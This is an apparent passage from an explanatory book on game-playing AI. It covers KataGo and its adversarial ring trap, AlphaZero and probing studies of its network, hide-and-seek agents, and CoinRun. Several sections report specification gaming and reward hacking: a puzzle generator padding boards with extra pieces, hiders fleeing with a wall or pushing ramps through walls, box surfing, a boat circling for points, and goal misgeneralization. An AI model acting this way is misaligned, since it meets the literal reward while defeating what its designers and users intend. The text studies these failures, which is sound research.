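Wiener wanted people to be able to check and correct a machine while it runs. KataGo's developers could correct the program whenever somebody showed them a failure, but they could not predict the next failure from its excellent results or its own confidence. Researchers could partly explain the fault, because a few units in one layer of the network responded very differently when a single stone broke the ring, but they could not remove it with that explanation alone.

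### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match against KataGo. He began each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He lost the first game and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that professionals with the same handicap usually lose about nine out of ten casual games against FineArt, another leading program.

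The result does not mean that humans have caught up. Shin gave back about 7 points of his head start in the third game, and KataGo's settings for handicap games, which make it play more aggressively on the assumption that its opponent cannot search as deeply, were apparently switched off. KataGo also did not search during Shin's turns. Morse expected the organisers to strengthen it for future matches.

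Shin did not use the ring trap. Morse thought it would no longer work anyway, because the developers had trained KataGo on the positions it used to get wrong. He is probably right about a person who copies the known trick, but a newly trained adversary might still succeed, since earlier versions also resisted the old attack until someone retrained the adversary. Morse believed that many other weaknesses exist, though most would be harder for people to understand.

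Shin did use his knowledge of how the program plays. In the second game he entered a long, complicated corner sequence. Morse thought KataGo's search would have treated it as difficult for an opponent to play correctly, but Shin had memorised the correct replies from KataGo's own analysis. In the third game he gave up small amounts of his lead to keep the position simple. Samuel had similarly noticed in the 1960s that the masters who beat his program were the ones who had asked how it worked.

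In the first game, this kind of reasoning hurt Shin. KataGo opened with a strange third move, and he concluded, probably wrongly given its settings, that it was playing to exploit him instead of looking for the best moves. He played too cautiously, then too aggressively to compensate, and lost.

Morse thought that Shin calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo in all three games, but that KataGo was better at judging the resulting positions, where a person might see two quite different outcomes and be unable to tell which was better. His account reverses the usual picture of computers as stronger at calculation than at judgment. Kit Woolsey had said much the same about TD-Gammon.

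### What players took from the programs

According to Morse, flexibility was a more important lesson from Go programs than the opening moves that many players expected everyone to copy after AlphaGo. Professionals used to learn long corner sequences and play them through to the end. The programs' games showed that a player can break off almost any sequence if something elsewhere on the board matters more. Players still memorise a few long sequences but now rely more on general principles. But Morse said top professionals no longer apply most of what they learn from the programs when they play one another.

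The benefit depends on how a player uses the program. Morse tests his theories on KataGo by predicting how a move will change the score and, when he is wrong, working out why. Before such programs existed, he would have needed access to much stronger players, probably in Asia. Weaker players are more likely to use the program just to look up answers. They become too sure that there is one right move. They also learn little if they look at the answer before forming a question. Cheating with AI is also common in online games.

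In a 2019 interview with the Yonhap news agency, listed in the *‘AlphaGo’ directory*, a bibliography of research and news on AlphaGo, Lee said he was quitting because he could not beat the programs. Shin studies with KataGo, but in commentaries on his own championship games he sometimes identifies one of its recommendations as an error and gives the move he considers correct, Morse said.

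## AlphaZero and the chess ideas taught to grandmasters

AlphaGo Zero had shown that a Go program could learn without human games. DeepMind then applied the same method to chess, where people had spent decades writing their knowledge into programs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which began with the rules and random moves. After four hours of training, it played better than Stockfish, an open-source program that had won the 2016 computer chess championship.

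Unlike AlphaZero, that version of Stockfish scored positions much as Samuel's program had, with a weighted sum of features that people had chosen, such as piece values, mobility and king safety. It also had a book of prepared openings and tables of solved endings, neither of which AlphaZero used.

### Learning from its own searches

AlphaZero has a single network that takes a position and outputs p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of the result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. These outputs guide the same kind of tree search that AlphaGo used. AlphaGo's move probabilities came from human games, so its search was slow to consider moves that people rarely play, whereas AlphaZero's come from its own searches. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move and recorded what share of them had tried each option. The network then learned to predict those shares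 without searching. Better predictions improved the next searches, which produced better training targets for the network.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a number called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

- z is the actual result of the game: −1, 0 or +1. The first term is therefore the squared error of the network's estimate.
- π lists the shares of the search that went to each move. The second term multiplies each share by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, adds up the products and reverses the sign. It is smallest when p equals π.
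- θ stands for all the network's weights, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. With the small constant c, this term discourages large weights, which can fit the training games too closely.

Suppose a position has two legal moves. The network gave the first a probability of 40%, but the search gave it 70% of the simulations. The network estimated the result, v, at 0.6, and AlphaZero went on to win, which counts as 1. The first term is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The second is −(0.7 × log 0.4 + 0.3 × log 0.6) = 0.79, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.61 if the network gave the moves probabilities of 70% and 30%. Training therefore pushes v towards 1 and the first move's probability towards 70%.

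The first term also closes the loophole that Samuel described in his footnote. A network that gave every position the same value would always be consistent, but its predictions of who won would still be wrong.

DeepMind specified the rules, a network layout that matched the board's grid, and a maximum length after which a game counted as a draw. The team also scaled the random variation in training to the typical number of legal moves. Apart from that variation, it used nearly the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but it trained a separate network for each. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

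### The match against Stockfish

In the first match, of 100 games at a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. Chess programs don't normally compete at a fixed minute per move, so the full evaluation, published in *Science* in December 2018, used longer games, with three hours for each side plus 15 seconds a move. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws in 1,000 games, which gave AlphaZero about 57% of the points. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book.

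AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so AlphaZero did not win by looking at more positions. The two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so it is hard to say whether the contest was exactly even. Training AlphaZero also took a lot of computing power. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the 44 million practice games.

### A rook behind, with the enemy queen shut in

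*AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) quoted the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who had analysed thousands of AlphaZero's games with Natasha Regan. He admired the way its pieces "swarm around the opponent's king". The program seemed to put less weight on material, the total value of the pieces on the board, than other programs did, and would sacrifice pieces early for an advantage that came much later.

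One game from the 2017 match shows this. Playing White, AlphaZero had fallen two pawns behind by move 15. On moves 18 and 19 it advanced a pawn on the edge of the board until it attacked Stockfish's queen. The queen retreated to h7, a cramped square beside its own king, and stayed there for 16 moves. By move 26 AlphaZero was a rook and a pawn behind, a deficit of six points on the usual scale, where a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. But Stockfish's remaining knight and one of its rooks had not moved, and its queen was doing little. AlphaZero captured the unmoved rook on move 33, which put it a point ahead, and won on move 117.

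A program that evaluates positions by counting pieces will choose a sacrifice only if its search reaches the point where it regains the material. AlphaZero's value network could rate a position highly before the material was regained, because it had learned from game results and its loss function has no term for material. However, DeepMind chose which games to publish, so such sacrifices may be more common in those games than in AlphaZero's play overall.

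AlphaZero's style was at least partly familiar to people. The former world champion Garry Kasparov was pleased to find it dynamic, "much like my own". Still, Hassabis considers it notable that AlphaZero found interesting new strategies in a game that players had already analysed heavily with strong programs.

### Human concepts inside the network

A program trained without human games might evaluate positions using features that mean nothing to a chess player. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tested this with linear probes, which are simple formulas used to try to detect a known concept in a network's internal activity.

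To probe for king safety, for example, McGrath and colleagues took 100,000 positions from human games and had Stockfish's code score the king's safety in each. They also recorded the numbers that one layer of AlphaZero's network produced for the same positions. The probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights fitted to reproduce Stockfish's scores. They then tested the probe on 30,000 other positions. If it predicts Stockfish's scores well for those positions, the layer contains information about king safety in an easily readable form. They repeated this for many concepts, for every layer, and for versions of the network saved during a million training steps. For comparison, they also probed the raw board and an untrained network.

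The probes detected many concepts poorly until about 32,000 training steps, when they improved sharply. A separate analysis measured how well human concepts predicted AlphaZero's value estimates. Material and space mattered after 2,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became detectable after 8,000 and important from about 32,000. Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, compared games between the saved versions before he saw these results. He found that the program learned in much the same order, first what pieces were worth and then which attacks on the king would succeed.

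After 128,000 training steps, the piece values that best explained AlphaZero's estimates were close to the conventional ones. AlphaZero learned the value of a rook from wins and losses, whereas Samuel had to set the relative value of kings and men himself. AlphaZero had therefore learned the usual values as averages, and its sacrifices were departures from them in particular positions.

McGrath and colleagues also compared separate training runs, which bears on Samuel's claim that a program's preferences derive from its author's. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. Two runs favoured one reply, with probabilities of 93% and 89%, and two more favoured the second, with 89% and 86%. The runs differed only in their random starting point. Nothing DeepMind wanted or wrote down favoured either reply, so the preference came from chance and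 from the games that followed. These figures describe the network before any search, which might change the move it plays.

Probes can show that information is present, but not that the program uses it. Stockfish has a feature called imbalance, which adjusts the score for particular combinations of pieces. Probes could read this feature from AlphaZero's early layers, yet it had almost no weight in AlphaZero's evaluations.

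Probes also find only the concepts that researchers already know to look for. Most of the improvement came in the first half of the network, and the team could not explain most of the patterns it found in later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change in a different grandmaster-level network, where the researchers could detect human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may hold ideas that people lack, or familiar ideas in a form that the probes cannot detect.

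### Extracting an unfamiliar idea

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the later layers of AlphaZero's network for ideas that human games lack. To check whether such ideas existed, they first fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games, and counted the independent patterns of activity in each set. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 patterns and the human games 7,857, a small difference in the expected direction.

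The team next collected positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Any idea that explained the disagreement was probably one the program had learned late. For each position, they looked for a concept vector, a list of weights on the network's internal numbers that, at each step, scores the line of play AlphaZero's search chose higher than the lines it rejected.

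Suppose a layer produced only two numbers, 0.8 and 0.3 for the chosen line and 0.2 and 0.6 for a rejected one. A vector with weights of 1 and 0 gives the lines scores of 0.8 and 0.2, which separates them using the first number alone. The real layers have thousands of numbers, and the method favours vectors that use as few of them as possible. A vector found this way can then be used to find other positions where the chosen line scores higher than a rejected one, and these positions serve as examples of the concept.

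Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so two filters followed:

1. *Teachability.* The team took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. A useful concept should help more than the same amount of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
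2. *Novelty.* They tried to rebuild each remaining vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games, then from patterns in human games. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match however many of them the team used. This removed another 27.1%.

Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 survived both filters.

In one example of a surviving concept, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on g5, where it provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the squares around Black's king, so the detour was not a waste of time. Four moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better game. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The plan combined familiar ideas in a way that was unfamiliar to strong players, and the grandmaster called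 it useful but "not natural".

### The test with four grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names the pupils as Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but without any explanation or label, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The puzzles were split randomly between the first and last tests. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

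| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, though the fourth only slightly. Results rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual calculation gives at least 0.3 for gains that varied this much across 13 concepts. The improvement is therefore less certain than they suggest.

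The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Some of the new puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned only that the answers tended to be strange, and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who search for unobvious moves for a living. A better test would give some players lessons on one concept and examine them on another. If they improved as much as players examined on the concept they were taught, the lessons would have taught a general habit.

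Another limitation is that the researchers scored the grandmasters by their agreement with AlphaZero, the reverse of Samuel's method of scoring his later program by its agreement with masters. AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, but a different move may sometimes be just as good. The study also did not follow the players into tournaments to see whether they used the ideas there.

### What teaching shows about originality

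If the effect is real, AlphaZero's ideas were not merely unpredictable. Unlike an observer of Turing's Manchester program, the grandmasters learned from a few examples to predict more of AlphaZero's moves in positions they had not seen, so the examples had something in common that a person could grasp. Samuel's explanation of his defeats, the computer's memory and speed, does not fit this result well, because a person cannot acquire either by studying a dozen puzzles.

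The study also makes it harder to credit the ideas to DeepMind. The company's researchers needed an elaborate search of the trained network to find these concepts. They could not say exactly what the examples of one concept had in common, even though they had isolated it as a list of numbers and used the examples to pass it on.

The evidence for novelty is weaker. The filter used AlphaZero's own network to compare AlphaZero's games with a sample of grandmasters' games. A concept could pass because it was rare in that sample, even if some players already knew it. The grandmasters know the game's literature, so their comments are useful here. They called some of the moves new, mostly because of how AlphaZero combined known ideas and the positions in which it applied them.

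Whether an idea can be taught doesn't show whether it is original. Players teach beginners to keep the king safe, which is an old idea, and a truly new idea might take too long to teach. Teaching a program's idea to people does show that the idea can last beyond the program's own games. The ring trap in Go is the clearer example of practical use, since Kellin Pelrine learned it from a program and then won real games with it.

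### Programs rewarded for surprising chess

AlphaZero's reward did not favour unusual moves. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) tried to reward some of the qualities that people associate with creativity. Their program, also from DeepMind, composes positions for a person to solve. It first learned from puzzles on the chess website Lichess, then trained on a reward of 1 for a position with a single clearly best move that was also counter-intuitive. The reward was 0 for other legal positions and −2 for illegal ones.

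The team measured counter-intuitiveness mainly by how deeply Stockfish had to search before it found the solution. A high score means the move is easy to miss at first glance but longer analysis supports it, as with move 37. In one of the resulting puzzles, White leaves both rooks undefended. After Black captures one, White makes a quiet queen move that lets Black take the other. White's queen and bishop then have an unstoppable attack.

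Training on this reward raised the share of counter-intuitive puzzles from 0.22% to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.1% in the Lichess collection. It also led to two kinds of specification gaming. The program often repeated a single high-scoring puzzle, and it learned to raise its score by adding pieces, such as a second white queen or a third black knight. Feng and colleagues stopped both by withholding the reward from boards with more of any piece than a game starts with, and from positions too similar to earlier ones. Much of the variety in the final puzzles therefore comes from rules the designers added after seeing what went wrong.

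Human experts rated the puzzles as more creative and enjoyable than composed puzzles from books, and close to classic compositions. Three well-known experts also praised a booklet of the puzzles. But the team had chosen the puzzles in the booklet based on their reward and aesthetic themes, so the praise reflects the team's selection as well as the program's work.

*Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the user more control by generating puzzles on a requested theme. Its positions are considerably more varied than those of Feng and colleagues, but slightly less counter-intuitive. The paper reports that it was easy to raise the scores for individual puzzles by accepting less variety, so a program can do better on these measures while producing fewer new ideas.

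## Hide-and-seek: tools and loopholes from the same training

The rules of chess and Go fix the legal moves in advance, but players in a simulated physical world can do whatever the simulator permits, including things its builders never considered. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in such a world. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes how the same training produced both the tool use that the researchers had hoped for and several ways of breaking the simulation.

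### The arena and the reward

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a square arena built with MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The arena has movable boxes and ramps, and fixed walls and rooms whose layout varies from game to game. Players can move, drag objects, and lock objects in place so that only their own team can unlock them. A game lasts 240 moves. The seekers cannot move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena.

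A neural network controls each player, using only what that player can observe. The networks learn through self-play from a simple reward. On each move after the preparation period, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. If all the hiders are out of sight for 100 of the remaining 144 moves, each hider scores 100 − 44 = 56 and each seeker scores −56. Players also lose 10 points for going too far outside the play area.

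Agents get no reward for touching a box, building a shelter or exploring, and the reward does not exclude any way of hiding. The whole team is penalized if any hider is seen, so hiders do best when they find a hiding place for everyone.

### Six stages of play

The players went through six stages. The running totals below come from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

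| Stage | Games played so far | New behaviour | Problem for the other team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing | from the start | Seekers chase and hiders run | Hiders are easy to see in the open |
| Shelters | about 25 million | Hiders barricade themselves in with boxes and walls | Seekers cannot see in or enter |
| Ramps | about 100 million | Seekers push a ramp against the shelter and climb in | Walls no longer protect the hiders |
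| Locked ramps | about 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | Seekers cannot bring a ramp to the shelter |
| Box surfing | almost 390 million | Seekers take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter | Locking the ramps is not enough |
| Locked boxes | 458 million | Hiders lock the boxes before the seekers can use them | Seekers have nothing to ride |

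The reward stayed the same, but each team's progress changed which actions earned it. At first, a seeker could find hiders by chasing them, so it gained little from climbing a ramp. Once the hiders had shut themselves in, chasing earned −1 on almost every move. A seeker that happened to climb a ramp and see over the wall did much better, so training made climbing more common. Researchers call this kind of sequence an autocurriculum, because each competitor's progress gives the other something new to learn.

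To see how much competition contributed, the team also trained players without it, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely been in. According to OpenAI, these players moved objects around with no apparent purpose, while the hide-and-seek players built shelters. The researchers made this comparison largely by eye, and shelters are easy for a person to recognise, but rewarding novelty alone did not lead to the same strategies.

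Competition alone was not enough either. Training runs with too little experience per update never reached the locked-ramp stage within their allotted games. Fewer stages appeared when the researchers varied the arena less. Through these choices, the designers affected how far the sequence went, though they did not specify the strategies.

The researchers had expected shelters, and none of the first four stages surprised them. They thought the locked ramps would be the last development. The players then went about 280 million games without a major new strategy before box surfing appeared. If the team had stopped training at 300 million games, it would have had little reason to suspect it had missed anything.

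### Running away, vanishing ramps and box surfing

In early versions of the game, the arena had no boundary. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, describes how the hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall and run away forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The hiders earned the full reward for hiding, and the seekers had no useful response. The team then enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving it.

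The hiders also found a fault in how MuJoCo handled contact between objects. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it went through the outer wall and the seekers could no longer use it. The researchers found such tricks by watching the players and then tried to fix the physics. "Before it happens, you never know," Yi Wu, one of the researchers, told Synced (*Why Playing Hide-and-Seek Could Lead AI to Humanlike Intelligence*, 2019).

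Box surfing was possible because the simulator moved players by applying a force directly to their bodies, whether or not they were touching the ground. A seeker could stand on a box, grip it, and push itself forward, taking the box along. A person standing on a crate cannot do this, because pulling the crate forward also pushes the person backward. The flaw was part of an ordinary action, since players used the same simplified force to move around normally.

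In an article for the news site Inverse, Benson (2019) quoted Baker as saying that box surfing had probably surprised the team most. The researchers kept it in the published experiment, and the hiders eventually learned to prevent it by locking the boxes.

### Different discoveries or different verdicts?

Locking a ramp at the edge of the arena and pushing it out through the edge both keep it away from the seekers, which helps the hiders earn more reward. The hiders learned both tactics through the same method. OpenAI presented the first as a milestone and tried to make the second impossible, which suggests that an exploit differs from other discoveries only in that the designer dislikes it.

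The disagreement over how to describe box surfing supports this view. Baker and colleagues counted it as one of their six stages of strategy, but also listed it among the ways players had exploited inaccuracies in the environment. Dharna and colleagues called it exploiting a bug, while Quanta Magazine described it as a more innovative use of tools than the programmers had imagined.

Tools and loopholes still differ in a way that does not depend on anyone's approval, because a loophole works only while a particular flaw remains. If the researchers repaired the walls, players could no longer push a ramp through them, but they could still lock the ramp. A shelter hides its occupants in any world where boxes are solid and block the view. Box surfing would fail if players could push themselves only while standing on the ground. Researchers can therefore test whether a strategy depends on a particular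 flaw by fixing the flaw and letting the players try again.

The designer still has to decide what counts as a flaw. OpenAI wanted strategies that a person might try in a physical game, so force from nowhere was a defect. In a cartoon game that isn't meant to be realistic, riding a box could be a normal move. But once the designer has chosen a standard, whether a strategy meets it is a question of fact.

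A strategy can be unexpected without exploiting a loophole. In a variant of the game with food in the arena, the hiders unexpectedly learned to trap the seekers, and trapping an opponent does not require faulty physics.

A strategy can therefore be original and also exploit a flaw, and box surfing arguably does both. The seekers combined a locked ramp, a box and their ability to grip objects to solve a problem the hiders had created. The strategy helped them win, and nobody on the research team had thought of it. The shelters are less original by this standard, because the researchers had predicted them and supplied suitable parts. Running away with a wall is better described as specification gaming, since it satisfied the reward while defeating the purpose of the game.

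Samuel could have replied that people had put the flaws in, since OpenAI chose how its players moved and MuJoCo's developers wrote the contact physics. The flaws were part of the specification, but nobody intended them to serve as hide-and-seek strategies. The players learned to use them that way during training.

### How general the skills were

Baker and colleagues tested whether the players could use their skills elsewhere. They gave them further training on five new tasks:

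- counting objects that had moved out of view
- finding and locking a box, then returning to the starting point
- locking several boxes in the correct order
- placing boxes at marked positions
- building a shelter around an object

The researchers compared the hide-and-seek players with players trained from scratch and players first trained to seek unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek players did better than both groups on the two locking tasks and on placing boxes at marked positions. They had no advantage in building a shelter, although they had built shelters in millions of games.

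OpenAI acknowledged that even the successful transfers did not greatly improve performance or learning speed. The players could move objects precisely during hide-and-seek, but could not readily use this skill in another setting. The researchers suspected that the networks had learned the skill in a form too entangled with others to adapt easily.

Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist then at the University of Stuttgart, asked whether such work aimed to fit agents to one niche, as evolution can, or to reproduce the ability of people and other animals to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. The transfer results suggest that the hide-and-seek players were much closer to being fitted to one niche. That is a reason not to infer a broad understanding of tools from box surfing, though it doesn't make the behavior any less new.

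### Later experiments with competing learners

Drone racing is a stricter test of whether competition can produce strategies that don't depend on simulator flaws. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained pairs of simulated drones to race through gates, then flew the trained controllers on real drones without further training. A drone received 10 points for passing a gate while leading, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first. It lost points for crashing and for abrupt turning commands. The drones learned to fly fast, overtake and block, although they received no points specifically for doing so.

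The usual method trains a drone alone and rewards it for getting closer to the next gate, which discourages it from moving away from the gate to get round an obstacle. Pasumarti and colleagues found that the competitive controllers did better, especially on courses with obstacles, and transferred more reliably to real drones. A strategy that relied on something like box surfing would probably have failed in that transfer, because real air and motors do not reproduce a simulator's mistakes. However, the experiment was much smaller than OpenAI's, and the drones earned points for each gate, which gave them more guidance than a reward only for winning.

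Competition does not always keep producing different strategies. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. Overwriting an opponent's instructions would be sabotage in most software, but in Core War it is a standard way to win. Here too, whether an action counts as a strategy or an attack depends on the designer's rules.

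In each round, the language model proposed and modified programs, and the method selected one that did well against all the previous winners. A program developed in a single round typically beat only about 28% of 294 human-written programs. Over many rounds the new programs became more general, but programs from separate runs also came to behave similarly. The method itself may lead programs to change less in later rounds, because each new opponent makes up a smaller share of the growing field.

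*AgentGarten* (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with a pretrained AI model, which already had general knowledge of objects and tools. One hider prepared the arena before one seeker took over. The agents saw the world through generated images and acted by writing short programs. After every five games, they reviewed them and added written lessons for the next round. Hiders used panels to build a shelter by the fourth round, and seekers used a ramp to cross walls by the tenth. In one game a seeker's jump fell short, so it moved the ramp closer and tried again.

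Ten rounds are only 50 games, whereas OpenAI's 2019 agents played about 100 million before they began using ramps. But those agents started with random networks and had to discover what a ramp could do, while the newer agents could draw on what people had written about ramps, possibly including accounts of OpenAI's experiment. Their quick progress is good evidence that they could apply a familiar idea, but weak evidence that they got the idea from competing.

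## A boat race and a coin: two ways to miss the intended goal

The hide-and-seek players exploited faults in a simulator, but a learning program can also miss its designers' goal in a game that works as built. Two experiments are the standard examples. In one, an agent (a program that acts in an environment) got a very high score in a boat race without finishing it. In the other, an agent trained to collect a coin ran to the end of the level regardless of where the coin was.

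### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent they trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for completing the course. Clark and Amodei assumed the score would reflect progress in the race and included the game in an internal benchmark for learning programs.

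The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally. Anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that it raced better than people.

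An invented example shows how circling can score more than finishing the course. Suppose a game lasts 60 seconds and each target is worth 10 points. A boat that completes the course hits 25 targets and gets a 50-point bonus, for a total of 300 points, and then can score nothing more. A boat that circles in the lagoon hits three targets every 5 seconds, which comes to 360 points over the full game.

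finishing = 25 × 10 + 50 = 300

circling = (60 ÷ 5) × 3 × 10 = 360

A bigger bonus can fix this, but how big depends on the length of the game. Here, anything above 110 would make finishing the better choice. If the game lasts 120 seconds, circling earns 720 points and the bonus has to exceed 470. With no time limit, and with later points counting as much as earlier ones, no bonus is big enough.

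A sounder repair is to give each place on the course a value that rises towards the finish, and to reward every move by the change in that value. Moving from 40 to 45 earns 5 points and drifting back loses 5, so a full circle earns nothing. Researchers call this potential-based reward shaping. Victoria Krakovna's collection *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a program from 1998 that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. It received a reward for progress towards a goal but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles around the goal.

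### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Samuel's footnote about a scoring formula that counts only the squares on the board describes a case he prevented. Many later cases come from digital evolution, in which a program makes altered copies of candidate solutions, scores them, and breeds from the best. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) published 32 first-hand accounts from researchers in the field. They chose the accounts for being surprising, so the collection is better evidence of how such cases happen than of how often they do.

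One example comes from a 1997 course at the University of Texas at Austin, where students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by opening with a move an enormous distance away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the game.

Another concerns the Atari game Q\*bert. An evolutionary program from the University of Freiburg found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without starting the second. Instead, the platforms blinked and the program kept gaining points, which raised the best recorded score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Even the developers of the original game, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

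Krakovna's collection also has a borderline case from simulated football. The player faces only a goalkeeper and is supposed to shoot. Instead it kicks the ball out of play, so the goalkeeper has to throw it back in, and the player then has a clear shot. This produces a goal, so it counts as gaming only if the designers wanted the player to learn to beat a goalkeeper.

Krakovna and colleagues accept that the judgment of such cases depends on the observer's purpose. A loophole is a good sign to someone testing a learning method, because the program has found a new way to get reward, but it is a failure to someone who wants the task done. They put AlphaGo's move 37 on the same spectrum as these exploits and say they have no objective way to divide that spectrum. In their view, the same search for reward produces a good new move when the specification is right and an exploit when it is wrong.

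### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between. The coin is the only source of reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin could be anywhere the character could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end.

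They still got the coin quite often, because it frequently lay in their path. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports a replication in which the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by calculating how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if it were invisible. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than such an agent would, so it is slightly too strong to say that they ignored it.

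To find out what the agents were heading for, the team let them pass through the wall at the end of the level. Agents reached the wall 114 times, and each time they ran through it and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The same agent had therefore learned two substitutes for the coin: moving right, which guided its actions, and being near the wall, which raised its reward estimates.

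When the coin's position was random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably, and more variety helped further. Moving the target only slightly from its usual place was less effective. In a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept heading for the corner until that region was quite large.

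### A wrong reward and an unsettled goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this kind of failure by three conditions. In the new setting, the program can still achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour does not fit that goal and does fit another. The definition does not require the program to represent a goal internally or to want anything. It excludes incompetence, as when one agent got stuck after the researchers turned its view upside down.

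Langosco and colleagues tried to measure that distinction in a small grid. They compared how well a path fit an agent pursuing some goal with how well it fit one merely reacting to whatever it faced. A path to the place where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while a path that mostly wandered had about 7%. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that neither team formally defines how low the reward must fall to count as a failure. This matters for the CoinRun figures because 59% looks poor only when compared with the right baseline.

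| | Boat race | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Points for targets, a poor stand-in for finishing | Points for the coin, as intended |
| Unwanted behaviour | Circling in the lagoon | Running to the end of the level |
| When it appears | During training | After the coin moves |
| Reward earned | More than finishing would bring | Less than seeking the coin would bring |

The last two rows matter most to a designer. The boat's score doesn't reveal the problem, but anyone who watches the boat for a minute can see it. The coin agent's behaviour looks perfect throughout training, and the problem appears only when the conditions change.

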